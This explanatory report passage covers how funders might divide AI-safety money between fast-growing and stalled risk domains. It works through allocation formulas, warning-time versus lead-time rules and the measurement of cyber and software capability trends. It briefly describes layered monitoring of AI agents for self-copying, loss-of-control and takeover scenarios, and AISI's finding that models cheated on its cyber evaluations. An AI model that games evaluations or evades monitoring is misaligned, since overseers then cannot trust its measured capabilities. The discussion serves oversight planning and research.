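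*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the US policy research organisation RAND, divides policies into those that make sense only on particular timelines and those that are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different paradigm. Aggressive near-term safety requirements are in the first group. The second includes technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. Sarma and colleagues think these investments last because they build institutions rather than bet on a particular technical design.

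They also acknowledge a weakness in a common argument for preparation, that being underprepared is worse than being overprepared. This argument can justify almost any amount of spending if pushed far enough, because someone can always point to a possible catastrophe. Money spent on a speculative scenario also can't be spent on present problems. Under the shortest timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, so they advise starting at once and favouring actions that people can carry out quickly.

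Their recommendations combine other people's forecasts and arguments, so they do not show whether such investments have paid off in the past. They also do not settle how to divide money among domains. A government office that can evaluate AI systems may stay useful when the training paradigm changes, but it will be little help with questions about viruses if it employs only software engineers.

### Measures that do not depend on the domain

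Some safety measures protect against misuse or loss of control in almost any domain. They are an attractive hedge because funders can pay for them without guessing which capability will grow next.

Securing model weights, for example, reduces the danger from every capability a model has, including any that nobody has noticed yet. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and can train away its refusals. Security does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights.

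Monitoring works in a similar way. Shah and colleagues describe a hierarchy in which classifiers that need little compute screen a large volume of activity, a slower reasoning model can take a closer look, and people audit by hand. Developers can use the same structure to look for malicious code, dangerous laboratory questions or an AI agent's attempts to copy itself. For AI agents, Shah and colleagues also stress restricting which tools a system may use, which limits the damage whatever the system's goal.

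Shah and colleagues group risks by the measures that would prevent them, so their categories cut across the usual domains. If someone deliberately sets an AI system loose, Shah and colleagues expect the right defences to resemble those against terrorists who want weapons. If a system escapes control without anyone intending it, the defences are those for misaligned AI. They expect neither set of defences to be enough if people gradually hand over decisions until they no longer have real control. That problem would need its own approach, so even a plan designed to be general leaves out part of the loss-of-control domain.

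Evaluation infrastructure is the third measure of this sort. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. They want ongoing funding for evaluators outside the AI laboratories, who would write new questions, keep some tests secret and track performance on real tasks. They also want monitoring that can detect sudden changes as well as extrapolate trends, and they warn that annual assessments would be too slow if major advances come in the late 2020s. Evaluation infrastructure may be the best purchase for a funder worried about revivals, because it would give earlier warning in every domain the tests cover.

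Monitoring is limited by specialist knowledge, because someone has to specify what the system should look for. A virologist can distinguish a routine question about cell cultures from one that would help a person make a pathogen more transmissible, and a software engineer usually can't. Persuasion is harder to monitor, because a manipulative conversation may contain no forbidden facts. Someone has to decide where ordinary advice ends and manipulation begins, then measure whether people's beliefs or actions changed. Shah and colleagues' approach to misuse also depends on threat modelling, in which experts work out how a capability could lead to severe harm. They say it should extend to future capabilities, as long as this happens before the harm does.

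General measures can also fail in many domains at once. Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous capabilities will appear in frontier models from centralised developers. If they came instead from combining components that were each easy to reproduce, a malicious user could rebuild any safeguarded component without its safeguards. A funder who had relied on access controls in every domain would then be exposed in all of them. So general measures are a good first thing to fund as a hedge, but they need at least a few specialists in each domain to make them work.

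### Objections to spreading

Each team needs a minimum size, which is a serious problem for a funder who wants to cover every risk domain. Diversifying also takes up a funder's attention. Tomasik observes that finding one or two excellent small charities is hard enough, and that a donor who has to find dozens will be less sure of each. Funders can respond by supporting fewer teams and making sure each can function, or by sharing the work with other funders. A foundation that cannot afford a working persuasion team would do better to pay for persuasion tests at an organisation that already has the staff and computing power than to hedge with an understaffed one.

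Another objection is that funders should weigh a scenario by its leverage, meaning how much a given amount of effort changes the outcome, as well as by its probability. Leverage depends on who is acting, so researchers and funders can reasonably prioritise different scenarios. If transformative AI arrives very soon, few people will have prepared, so an experienced researcher who can start today may make an unusually large difference. A funder with a large budget may have more effect if transformative AI arrives later, because new organisations need years to hire and grow.

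Concentrating funding in one domain does not always achieve the most per grant. One more grant may do less in a crowded, fast-growing domain than in a stalled one with only a handful of researchers. But a grant to an uncrowded domain may also achieve little, because researchers who start early may work on the wrong thing, as Ord warned in 2014. A funder has to ask what a standing team could do in the first months of a revival that a new team could not. Good answers include running trusted tests straight away and already having access to the data, while "raising awareness" is a weaker one.

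Critics can also say that "diversify" is an excuse for not ranking anything. It often is, since giving something to everyone spares a funder from telling any applicant that their field matters less. But a portfolio can be heavily weighted, and Karnofsky says explicitly that diversification does not mean dividing resources evenly. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes a portfolio across scenarios in which AI safety is easy, difficult but achievable, or essentially impossible. The company aimed mainly at the middle group, where it thought research was most likely to change the result. In the pessimistic scenarios, its task would be to raise the alarm. Those scenarios differ in how hard safety is, but a funder can allocate money across risk domains in the same way, putting most of it where work has the largest expected effect and a smaller amount elsewhere for a specific purpose.

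### What the hedge protects against

A funder needs to specify what a hedge is meant to protect against. A funder who keeps a biology team "in case things change" cannot tell whether the team is the right size, what it should prepare, or when to close it.

RAND researchers developed a method for planning under uncertainty in the early 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had upset the US Army's long-range plans. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) argued in *Assumption-Based Planning* that planning from trends works in stable times but can go badly wrong in uncertain ones. They started instead with the assumptions behind an existing plan and asked which might fail. For each vulnerable assumption, planners look for signposts, events that show it is becoming weaker or stronger. They then choose shaping actions to influence whether the assumption fails, and hedging actions to prepare the organisation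 in case it does.

A funder who has put most of its money into cyber could apply this method to manipulation. The funder is assuming that AI systems will not become much better at changing people's minds. That assumption could fail if a developer found a way to reward a model for shifting beliefs over weeks of conversation. A signpost might be a large jump in scores on tests that follow the same people over time. Persuading developers not to train on such rewards would be a shaping action, and maintaining a small team that can run the long tests would be a hedging action. Describing how the assumption could fail also shows that a team that tests only single conversations would be a poor hedge.

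Dewar and colleagues describe how Shell used signposts when it was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The plan assumed that gas prices would hold, which depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit Soviet gas and oil to 35% of the market. Shell's planners worked out what political change in the Soviet Union might end the limit and who might lead that change, and their list of possible leaders included Mikhail Gorbachev. The example is impressive, but people retell successful forecasts more often than failed ones, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

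Their rule for deciding whether to act now is to compare warning time with lead time. Under this rule, a planner who expects no warning can still wait if the organisation can respond quickly after the failure.

Good signposts are not always available. Participants in one Army exercise imagined a future in which the Army turned from international work to domestic problems. They tried hard but could not find a single event that would clearly signal that this future had arrived. A funder may face the same difficulty with a capability whose tests are few or unreliable, and would then have to build the team without waiting for a signal.

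## A model of the split between a fast-growing and a stalled domain

Both positions depend on how much the next unit of effort would achieve in each domain. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes a simple formula for comparing these values. The paper addresses whether AI safety researchers should prepare for AI that arrives soon or decades later, but the formula works for any two catastrophic risks.

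### The value of one more unit of work

The model splits the value of extra work on a risk X into two parts:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

Here p(X) is the chance that the world will have to face the risk, and m(X) is the chance that one more unit of work will solve it. A unit could be a researcher-year or a fixed sum of money.

The second part is hard to estimate because nobody knows how difficult the problem is. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem has a threshold, so that enough work solves it completely and anything less achieves nothing. If people cannot place the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten, they can treat every doubling of difficulty as equally likely, over a plausible range from x to y. The chance that z units of work are enough is then

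P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

For example, suppose a defence would take somewhere between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years to develop. A hundred researcher-years give a one in three chance of success, and a thousand give two in three. Each doubling adds about ten percentage points but takes twice as many additional researcher-years as the one before. The marginal chance of success is inversely proportional to the total effort, so one extra researcher-year adds about 0.14 percentage points when the total is 100 and about 0.014 when the total is 1,000.

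Whole fields may behave in a similar way. Cotton-Barratt considers a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude and are mostly unrelated to their benefits. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of total effort brings roughly the same benefit. This pattern tends not to hold near the beginning or end of a field, so it may not apply to a stalled domain, where work may have barely begun.

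The model then makes two adjustments. The relevant total, r, includes all the work that people will have done by the time they need a solution, and not only the work done so far. The other adjustment is n, which measures how relevant work done now will turn out to be. It is lower for distant threats, for the reasons Ord gives under the name of nearsightedness. So m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X), and the comparison between risks A and B becomes

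v(A)/v(B) = p(A)/p(B) × n(A)/n(B) × r(B)/r(A)

The last fraction is inverted because extra work is worth less where more has already been done. The full model has another factor, which accounts for how wide the range of possible difficulty is for each problem. Cotton-Barratt drops it from the simple version because its effect is rarely large. Even if one problem's possible difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio changes only by a factor of two.

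### Early and late AI

Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, and "later" as 20 to 70 years away. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio. By the median guesses, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and the late problem would eventually receive 10 times as much work. That gives

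0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

An extra unit of direct work was therefore worth about three times as much on the early scenario, even though that scenario was less than a quarter as likely.

This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. A second version makes the opposite assumption, that a field grows exponentially from whatever work it already has. Someone who enlarges the field by 1% today leaves it 1% larger at every later date. Because success depends on the logarithm of total effort, that 1% is worth the same whenever the solution is needed, so only the probabilities and the present sizes of the two fields matter. The median guess was that people had done three times as much work relevant to the late scenario, which gives

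0.22 × 3 = 0.66

The late scenario now comes out ahead by a factor of about 1.5. Cotton-Barratt thought both versions were unrealistic and that the truth probably lay between them.

These figures rest on eight people's guesses for the ratio of probabilities, made after a discussion, and only five guesses for each of the other ratios. The guesses for relative total work ran from 1.4 to 30. With the other medians unchanged, using those extremes changes the answer from 3.3 to 0.46 or 9.9. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither scenario beat the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good project in one could easily be better than a typical project in the other, and the numbers can't support much more than that.

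### Dividing 100 units between two domains

A funder can use the same reasoning to divide a budget between a fast-growing domain and a stalled one. As a hypothetical example, suppose the fast-growing domain has a 0.8 chance of mattering and already receives 300 units of effort, while the stalled domain has a 0.2 chance and receives 20. The funder has 100 new units to allocate. For now, assume that nobody else will add any, that the possible harms are equal, and that present work is equally relevant to both domains.

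If the funder gives a units to the fast domain and b to the stalled one, the best split makes the last unit equally valuable in each:

0.8 / (300 + a) = 0.2 / (20 + b), with a + b = 100

Cross-multiplying and dividing by 0.2 gives 4 × (20 + b) = 300 + a. Replacing a with 100 − b:

80 + 4b = 400 − b
5b = 320
b = 64, a = 36

The stalled domain gets 64 of the 100 units, even though it is only a quarter as likely to matter as the fast domain. At the start, a unit is worth 3.75 times as much in the stalled domain, so the first 55 units all go there. Of the remaining 45, the funder gives 36 to the fast domain and 9 to the stalled one. A funder with fewer than 55 units would give the fast domain nothing.

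The final totals are 336 and 84, or 80% and 20% of all the effort in the two domains. If neither domain had started with any effort, the new money would also split 80 to 20. This fits a conjecture in Cotton-Barratt's essay on fields that people who know the benefits of solving several problems, but not their difficulty, should work on all of them in proportion to the benefits. The funder in the example departs from this split only because earlier funders left the stalled domain with less than its share of the effort.

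Getting the split exactly right matters less than avoiding one extreme. The benefit of each split is proportional to 0.8 × ln((300 + a)/300) + 0.2 × ln((20 + b)/20):

| Fast domain | Stalled domain | Benefit, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 61% |
| 80 | 20 | 87% |
| 50 | 50 | 99% |
| 36 | 64 | 100% |
| 0 | 100 | 95% |

An even split loses almost nothing. Moving the first 20 units from the fast domain to the stalled one avoids two-thirds of the loss from funding only the fast domain. On these assumptions, a small team in the stalled domain is the part of the hedge most worth funding.

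A domain's growth rate enters the formula only through p and r. Fast growth raises p because it makes a risk more likely to arrive, and it raises r because it attracts other funders. A funder who sees a rising trend should therefore adjust both terms. If other people were going to add another 300 units to the fast domain, all 100 of the funder's units should go to the stalled one.

### Adding time

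The split shows how much effort each domain should get, but not when. Money for the stalled domain could pay for a team now, or the funder could hold it back until the capability revives. Holding it back works only if warning time exceeds lead time, where

warning time = doublings left before danger × doubling time

Suppose four doublings are left and building a team takes 24 months. At AISI's faster cyber estimate, 4.7 months per doubling, the warning time is 18.8 months, about five months too short. At the slower estimate, 8 months per doubling, the warning time is 32 months, eight more than needed. The team is ready in time only if the doubling time is at least six months.

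If evaluators test the capability only once a year, the funder could notice the sign up to 12 months late. That would cut the 32 months of warning to 20, which is too short. The cost of waiting therefore includes frequent tests.

To derive a rule by comparing the costs, let p be the chance of a revival, C the cost of a team, and V the value of having the team ready when the revival comes, in the same units as C. For simplicity, assume that a late team achieves nothing and that the cost stays constant.

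- Building now is worth pV − C, because the funder pays whether or not the revival comes.
- Waiting is worth p(V − C) if the warning is long enough, because the funder pays only if the revival comes.
- Waiting is worth nothing if the warning is too short, though the funder still has the money.

When warning time exceeds lead time, the funder should keep a reserve and wait. This saves (1 − p)C on average, or 80% of the team's cost if the chance of revival is 20%. When lead time exceeds warning time, the funder should build the team early if pV is greater than C. At a 20% chance of revival, the team has to be worth more than five times its cost.

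A funder will rarely know which case applies. If there is a chance q that the warning will be too short, building early is better when

p × q × V > (1 − p(1 − q)) × C

If p is 0.2 and q is 0.5, V has to be more than nine times C, so uncertainty about the warning does not automatically favour a full team.

A cheaper option is to shorten the lead time. In the faster case above, the funder needs to save a little over five months, not 24. A small group that has already written the tests, arranged access to models and found people to hire might save that much. This is the best argument for standing capacity in a stalled domain, but it also limits how large that capacity should be, because only the slowest tasks need to be done in advance. The rest can wait until there are signs that the trend is changing.

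Military planners have relied heavily on estimates of warning time, which have to be checked continually. In 1919 the British Cabinet adopted the Ten Year Rule, which held that the country would have ten years' warning of a major war. Sharp defence cuts followed in the 1920s, and Britain dropped the rule in 1932 (Australian Army, 2026). Australia later made a similar assumption about a major conventional attack. According to CSIS's *The Clock Is Ticking*, Australia abandoned it in its 2020 defence update because planners could no longer count on having time to adjust their forces gradually.

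Economists have studied a related problem in business investment. Uncertainty usually gives a firm a reason to delay a project it cannot reverse, since waiting brings information. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, finds that this holds when construction is quick, but that more uncertainty can increase investment over some range when construction takes long enough. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* finds that, past a certain construction time and with no discounting of the future, a firm facing uncertainty should choose the same date and size of investment as a firm facing none. These models concern profits rather than catastrophes, but they also make the value of waiting depend on construction time.

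### What would change the split

The 64 units for the stalled domain depend heavily on the assumptions. Changing one at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Fast domain | Stalled domain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 64 |
| Returns diminish as Karnofsky guessed | 69 | 31 |
| Benefit grows with the square root of effort | 95 | 5 |
| Chance that the stalled domain matters falls to 10% | 73 | 27 |
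| That chance falls to 5% | 95 | 5 |
| Present work is half as relevant in the stalled domain | 52 | 48 |
| Harm is twice as great in the stalled domain | 0 | 100 |
| Harm is five times as great in the fast domain | 100 | 0 |

The shape of the returns may be the weakest assumption. Cotton-Barratt warns that replacing the logarithm with a different rate could change the model's conclusions substantially. Karnofsky guesses that ten times the money does twice as much good. Returns would then diminish more slowly than under the logarithm, and the stalled domain's share would halve. A square-root curve nearly eliminates that share. Cotton-Barratt's essay on fields gives some reason to take slower diminishing returns seriously. In one simulated field of 100 problems, where researchers worked on all the problems at once, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a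 factor of only about 1.4, whereas a logarithm would have halved it. Cotton-Barratt suspected that this was mostly an artefact, because the simulated field ran out of problems, while researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

Returns can also increase at first if a field needs a minimum size to be productive. If that minimum is 100 units, the 64 new units would bring the stalled domain to only 84 and achieve nothing. Giving it all 100 new units would take it just past the minimum, but they would do far more good in the fast domain.

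The chance of revival affects the split most when it is low. In the example, the stalled domain gets nothing if that chance is below 4%. Funders may also be tempted to lower their estimate because of hindsight. Cotton-Barratt points out that when an unlikely scenario doesn't happen, its probability seems in retrospect to have been close to zero, so people who prepared for it look foolish. If the 20% estimate is right, a team in the stalled domain will look like a waste four times out of five, and a funder who judges the team by that outcome will close it too early.

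The stalled domain also gets nothing if work in it is less than a fifth as useful as work in the fast one because nobody knows what form the revival will take. Ord warns that early research could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. If that discount applied only to the stalled domain, work there would fall below the cut-off. The model therefore supports funding work on a stalled capability that would be useful in many kinds of revival, such as tests and data access, rather than just any research on it.

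Cotton-Barratt's original comparison had no separate term for harm, because each scenario ended in the same sort of existential catastrophe. But the value of avoiding catastrophe can still differ between scenarios. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, estimates that the future would be worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research came by 2035 than if it came by 2027, assuming in both cases that AI does not take over. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the later scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the earlier one. Harm could differ much more between risk domains, since a pandemic could be far worse than a data breach.

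Forethought also thinks experienced researchers may have the most leverage in early scenarios and funders in later ones. If one domain grows quickly while the other stalls, specialists might therefore work on the urgent problem while funders use new money to build a field in the other domain.

Work that helps in both domains can be worth more than specialised work in either one. At the 36 and 64 split, another unit of specialised work is worth the same in each domain, so a unit of shared work is worth more if it is over half as useful in each domain as specialised work there. Security for model weights might meet that condition. A tool that detects malicious code probably wouldn't, since it does little against manipulation.

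The calculation can also give the wrong split when other funders respond to the same figures. Suppose two funders have 100 units each, and each gives 64 to the stalled domain without consulting the other. Together they give it 128, but the best joint split would give it only 84. The formula works for a single funder or for several who share their plans.

### Committing before anyone knows how well safety work pays

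All these calculations assume that funders know roughly how productive safety work will be. In two papers, the economist Li Gan examines what happens when they do not. The papers cover how one laboratory divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers, so they do not show how to divide money among risk domains. Their numbers also come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of losing control of AI is 75% if development goes at full speed.

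Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, imagines a regulator who must fix the laboratory's compute shares before learning which of 13 versions of safety technology is true. In the ten versions where safety research does not also advance capability, a fixed rule kept catastrophe risk within 0.28 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with the same options. The gap was much larger when safety research did advance capability, reaching 5.9 points in the main case. A regulator in this model therefore gains more from learning whether safety research advances capability than from learning exactly how productive that research is.

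The second paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), is less reassuring about early promises. It considers a regulator who promises both a monthly limit on risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. No plan can guarantee both if safety research might be less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. A plan that spends the first year entirely on safety and then resumes development can guarantee both if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed level.

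In Gan's basic scenario, it is best to learn first, because early knowledge protects every later model. But if safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, a 12-month pause works better when it starts about nine months into the period, leaving a 27% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%. A team preparing for a revival faces a similar risk, since a new training paradigm could make its early work obsolete just when it is needed.

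## How far measured growth rates can guide funding

A new defence team might be ready in time if cyber capability doubles every 8 months, but not if it doubles every 4.7 months. AISI produced both estimates within three months of each other, so a funder needs to know how it arrived at them.

### How AISI measures cyber growth

AISI's "narrow cyber suite" is a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. The tasks test skills such as web attacks and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which each model would succeed 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

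For each task, AISI gives the model a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. It describes the curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction.

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. It called this an upper bound, so it already thought that growth might be faster. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The earlier estimate also drew on models from 2023. The change of period probably explains part of the revision, so funders should not read the revision as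 a sudden acceleration over one winter.

In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had exceeded both trends, were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Capability can also jump between releases. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview outperformed the one it had tested first and became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

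AISI acknowledges weaknesses in its estimates. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and few people have been timed on any of the six. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the cap in place, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the cap. When models score almost perfectly on the longest tasks, evaluators cannot measure how quickly reliability would fall on longer ones. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Undetected cheating could inflate scores.

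To check whether one unusual model was driving the trend, AISI left out each model in turn. Its estimate of the doubling time from before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Those doubling times give 28-fold to 58-fold growth over two years, far above the eightfold growth from an 8-month doubling time. So the fast trend does not depend on any single model. But this check cannot detect an error that affects every model, such as experts overestimating how long the hardest tasks take.

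### The effect of the token cap

The token cap affects the measured growth rate as well as the measured level of capability. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. The larger budget also raised the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, a gain that would take about 13 months at 4.7 months per doubling.

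A fixed token cap understates newer models' advantage because longer tasks need more tokens. Across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. The cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, on which newer models would have outperformed older ones. For example, no model could complete a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

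The right token budget depends on which attacker a funder is worried about. A state agency can afford far more tokens than a lone criminal can, though falling prices will make large budgets affordable for both. A funder worried about criminals should ask for results at a budget criminals could afford, while one worried about states should look at results at the highest budget available.

### Comparison with software

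METR's software trend has also become steeper. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around 7 months for 2019 to 2025. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives about 3.6 months. Doubling every 7 months means growth of about 3.3-fold in a year, while doubling every 3.6 months means about tenfold.

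Kinniment and colleagues also found that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR needed new tasks because the older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours, as it had warned since May 2026. Even in the older set, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The recent part of the trend, which matters most for the next grant, therefore depends on the weakest human timings.

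The cyber and software figures are close to each other, and Lyptus Research's cyber estimate of 5.7 months is similar. This makes it less likely that one odd set of tasks produced the trend. But the three estimates are not fully independent, because they come from testing many of the same models on overlapping skills, and all measure difficulty by how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler also raises the possibility that METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would have underestimated growth.

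Funders also can't tell from a good fit to past data when growth will slow. METR found that an exponential fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. It did not use an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, because it had seen no slowdown. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve will level off.

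Some critics think the trend overstates what models can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At 80% success, his reconstruction of the benchmark trend gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict.

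Naam's ratios are rough, because he converts scores on a general index into horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. The gap probably matters more for AI research than for cyberattacks, because a research project can fail in ways that take months to discover, whereas an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked. Cyber work is closer to the checkable tasks in a benchmark, although real networks have defenders, unlike AISI's test networks.

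### Different measures in different domains

Few other domains have a measure comparable to the time horizon. Evaluators choose measures to suit each subject, and a growth rate on one measure often has no equivalent on another.

| Domain | What evaluators measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Length of task that a model completes | Few long tasks have human timings |
| Biology, on a computer | Score on questions, compared with experts | A score cannot exceed 100% |
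| Biology, in a laboratory | Share of novices who complete a procedure | Few people finish, so estimates are uncertain |
| Manipulation | Change in people's opinions | Opinions can move only so far, and audiences differ |
| Loss of control | Success on simplified steps, such as self-copying | A real attempt needs many steps in a row |

Biologists with PhDs scored 38% on AISI's test of biology knowledge, and by 2025 the best models had beaten that by about 60%, which means a score of about 61%. That score cannot double, because the maximum is 100%. A funder who compared it with the length of cyber tasks models can complete would see progress in biology slow as models approached full marks, even if they were learning as fast as ever.

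The choice of measure can also change how large a gain appears. On AISI's self-replication tests, the success rate rose about twelvefold in roughly two years, from about 5% to about 60%, but the failure rate fell by a factor of only about 2.4, from about 95% to about 40%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem, because none has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, the way degrees Celsius do for temperature. Time horizons are better than most measures because hours mean something outside the test, but Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's tasks and found that equal multiples of a horizon are not equally hard to achieve.

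Evaluators can sometimes see progress but not measure its rate. METR asks models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then grade. Newsroom America reports that the best attempts were "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. A funder who considered only capabilities with a published doubling time would miss the progress in designing evaluations.

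### Test scores and real help in biology

Even a well-measured score may not match the help a model gives in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial held in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks to work through tasks that together model producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no written procedures or human guidance.

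Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Neither this difference nor those on individual tasks were statistically significant. The biggest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

Scores on written tests would have suggested a much larger effect. AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for those with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, although on a long-form virology test, novices with AI did no better than those without it.

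The laboratory trial suggests reasons for the difference. Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials for work that involved designing DNA. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

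Too few people finished for the trial to distinguish a large reduction in the completion rate from a large increase, so a funder should not conclude that AI made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate ran from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it grew cells successfully about six days sooner. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

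Laboratory trials are also slow to run, and all three companies had released newer models by the time this one appeared in February 2026. A later model that gives correct DNA sequences could remove one of the main obstacles participants faced. The trial is good evidence that test scores exaggerated how much AI helped novices in mid-2025, but weak evidence about what novices could do with AI at the end of 2026.

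A funder's ranking of AI capabilities could depend on which measure they use. In 2025, models had overtaken experts on biology question tests but looked much less advanced in the laboratory.

### Whether capabilities rise together

If one general ability lay behind most capabilities, the lack of a common measure would matter less, because a funder could track that ability and expect each domain to follow. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure it. The index combines many benchmarks into one scale using item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In a simple version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two:

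P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

A is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the question, and s sets how sharply the success rate rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. The method can put easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale because enough models have been tested on more than one. The disadvantage, as Nguyen and Fithian note, is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it, whereas a time horizon is measured in hours of human work.

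The formula also explains why a flat score may be poor evidence of safety. Suppose s is 1, a test's difficulty is four units above the ability of today's best model, and each new generation gains one unit. On a 50-question test, the expected results are:

| Generation | Chance of a correct answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 2% | 1 |
| Next | 5% | 2 |
| Second | 12% | 6 |
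| Third | 27% | 13 |
| Fourth | 50% | 25 |

Evaluators comparing the first two rows would see one extra correct answer and could reasonably describe the capability as stalled. Yet general ability was rising at a constant rate, and three generations later the model gets half the questions right. If a general ability dominates, a funder should worry about a stalled domain whenever the general index is rising.

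The index assumes that a single ability exists, so it cannot prove that one does. There is fairly good evidence for one within software. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which estimates each AI's ability and how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer, with a simpler method that assumes the same steepness for every AI. The simpler method predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that one number per AI describes much of what it can do in software.

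Nguyen and Fithian's fullest statistical model needed an extra term because some AIs were consistently better or worse at particular tasks than their overall ability and the tasks' difficulty would predict. Similarly, AISI found that newer AI models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

The evidence is more mixed across risk domains. AISI saw rapid improvement in every domain it tested, and METR found similar exponential trends in several kinds of work. These results support the existence of a general ability less than they seem to, because more computing power and better data raise almost every score over the years. Scores in two domains would therefore rise together even if progress in each had its own causes.

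A better test is whether a sudden acceleration in one area shows up in the others. Epoch AI found an acceleration in programming and mathematics but not on the other measure it examined, which suggests that recent training methods helped some abilities much more than others. Extra computing power also helps unevenly. AISI found that larger token budgets helped most where an agent can check its own work, as in coding, cyber and mathematics tasks. On a healthcare benchmark, every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget.

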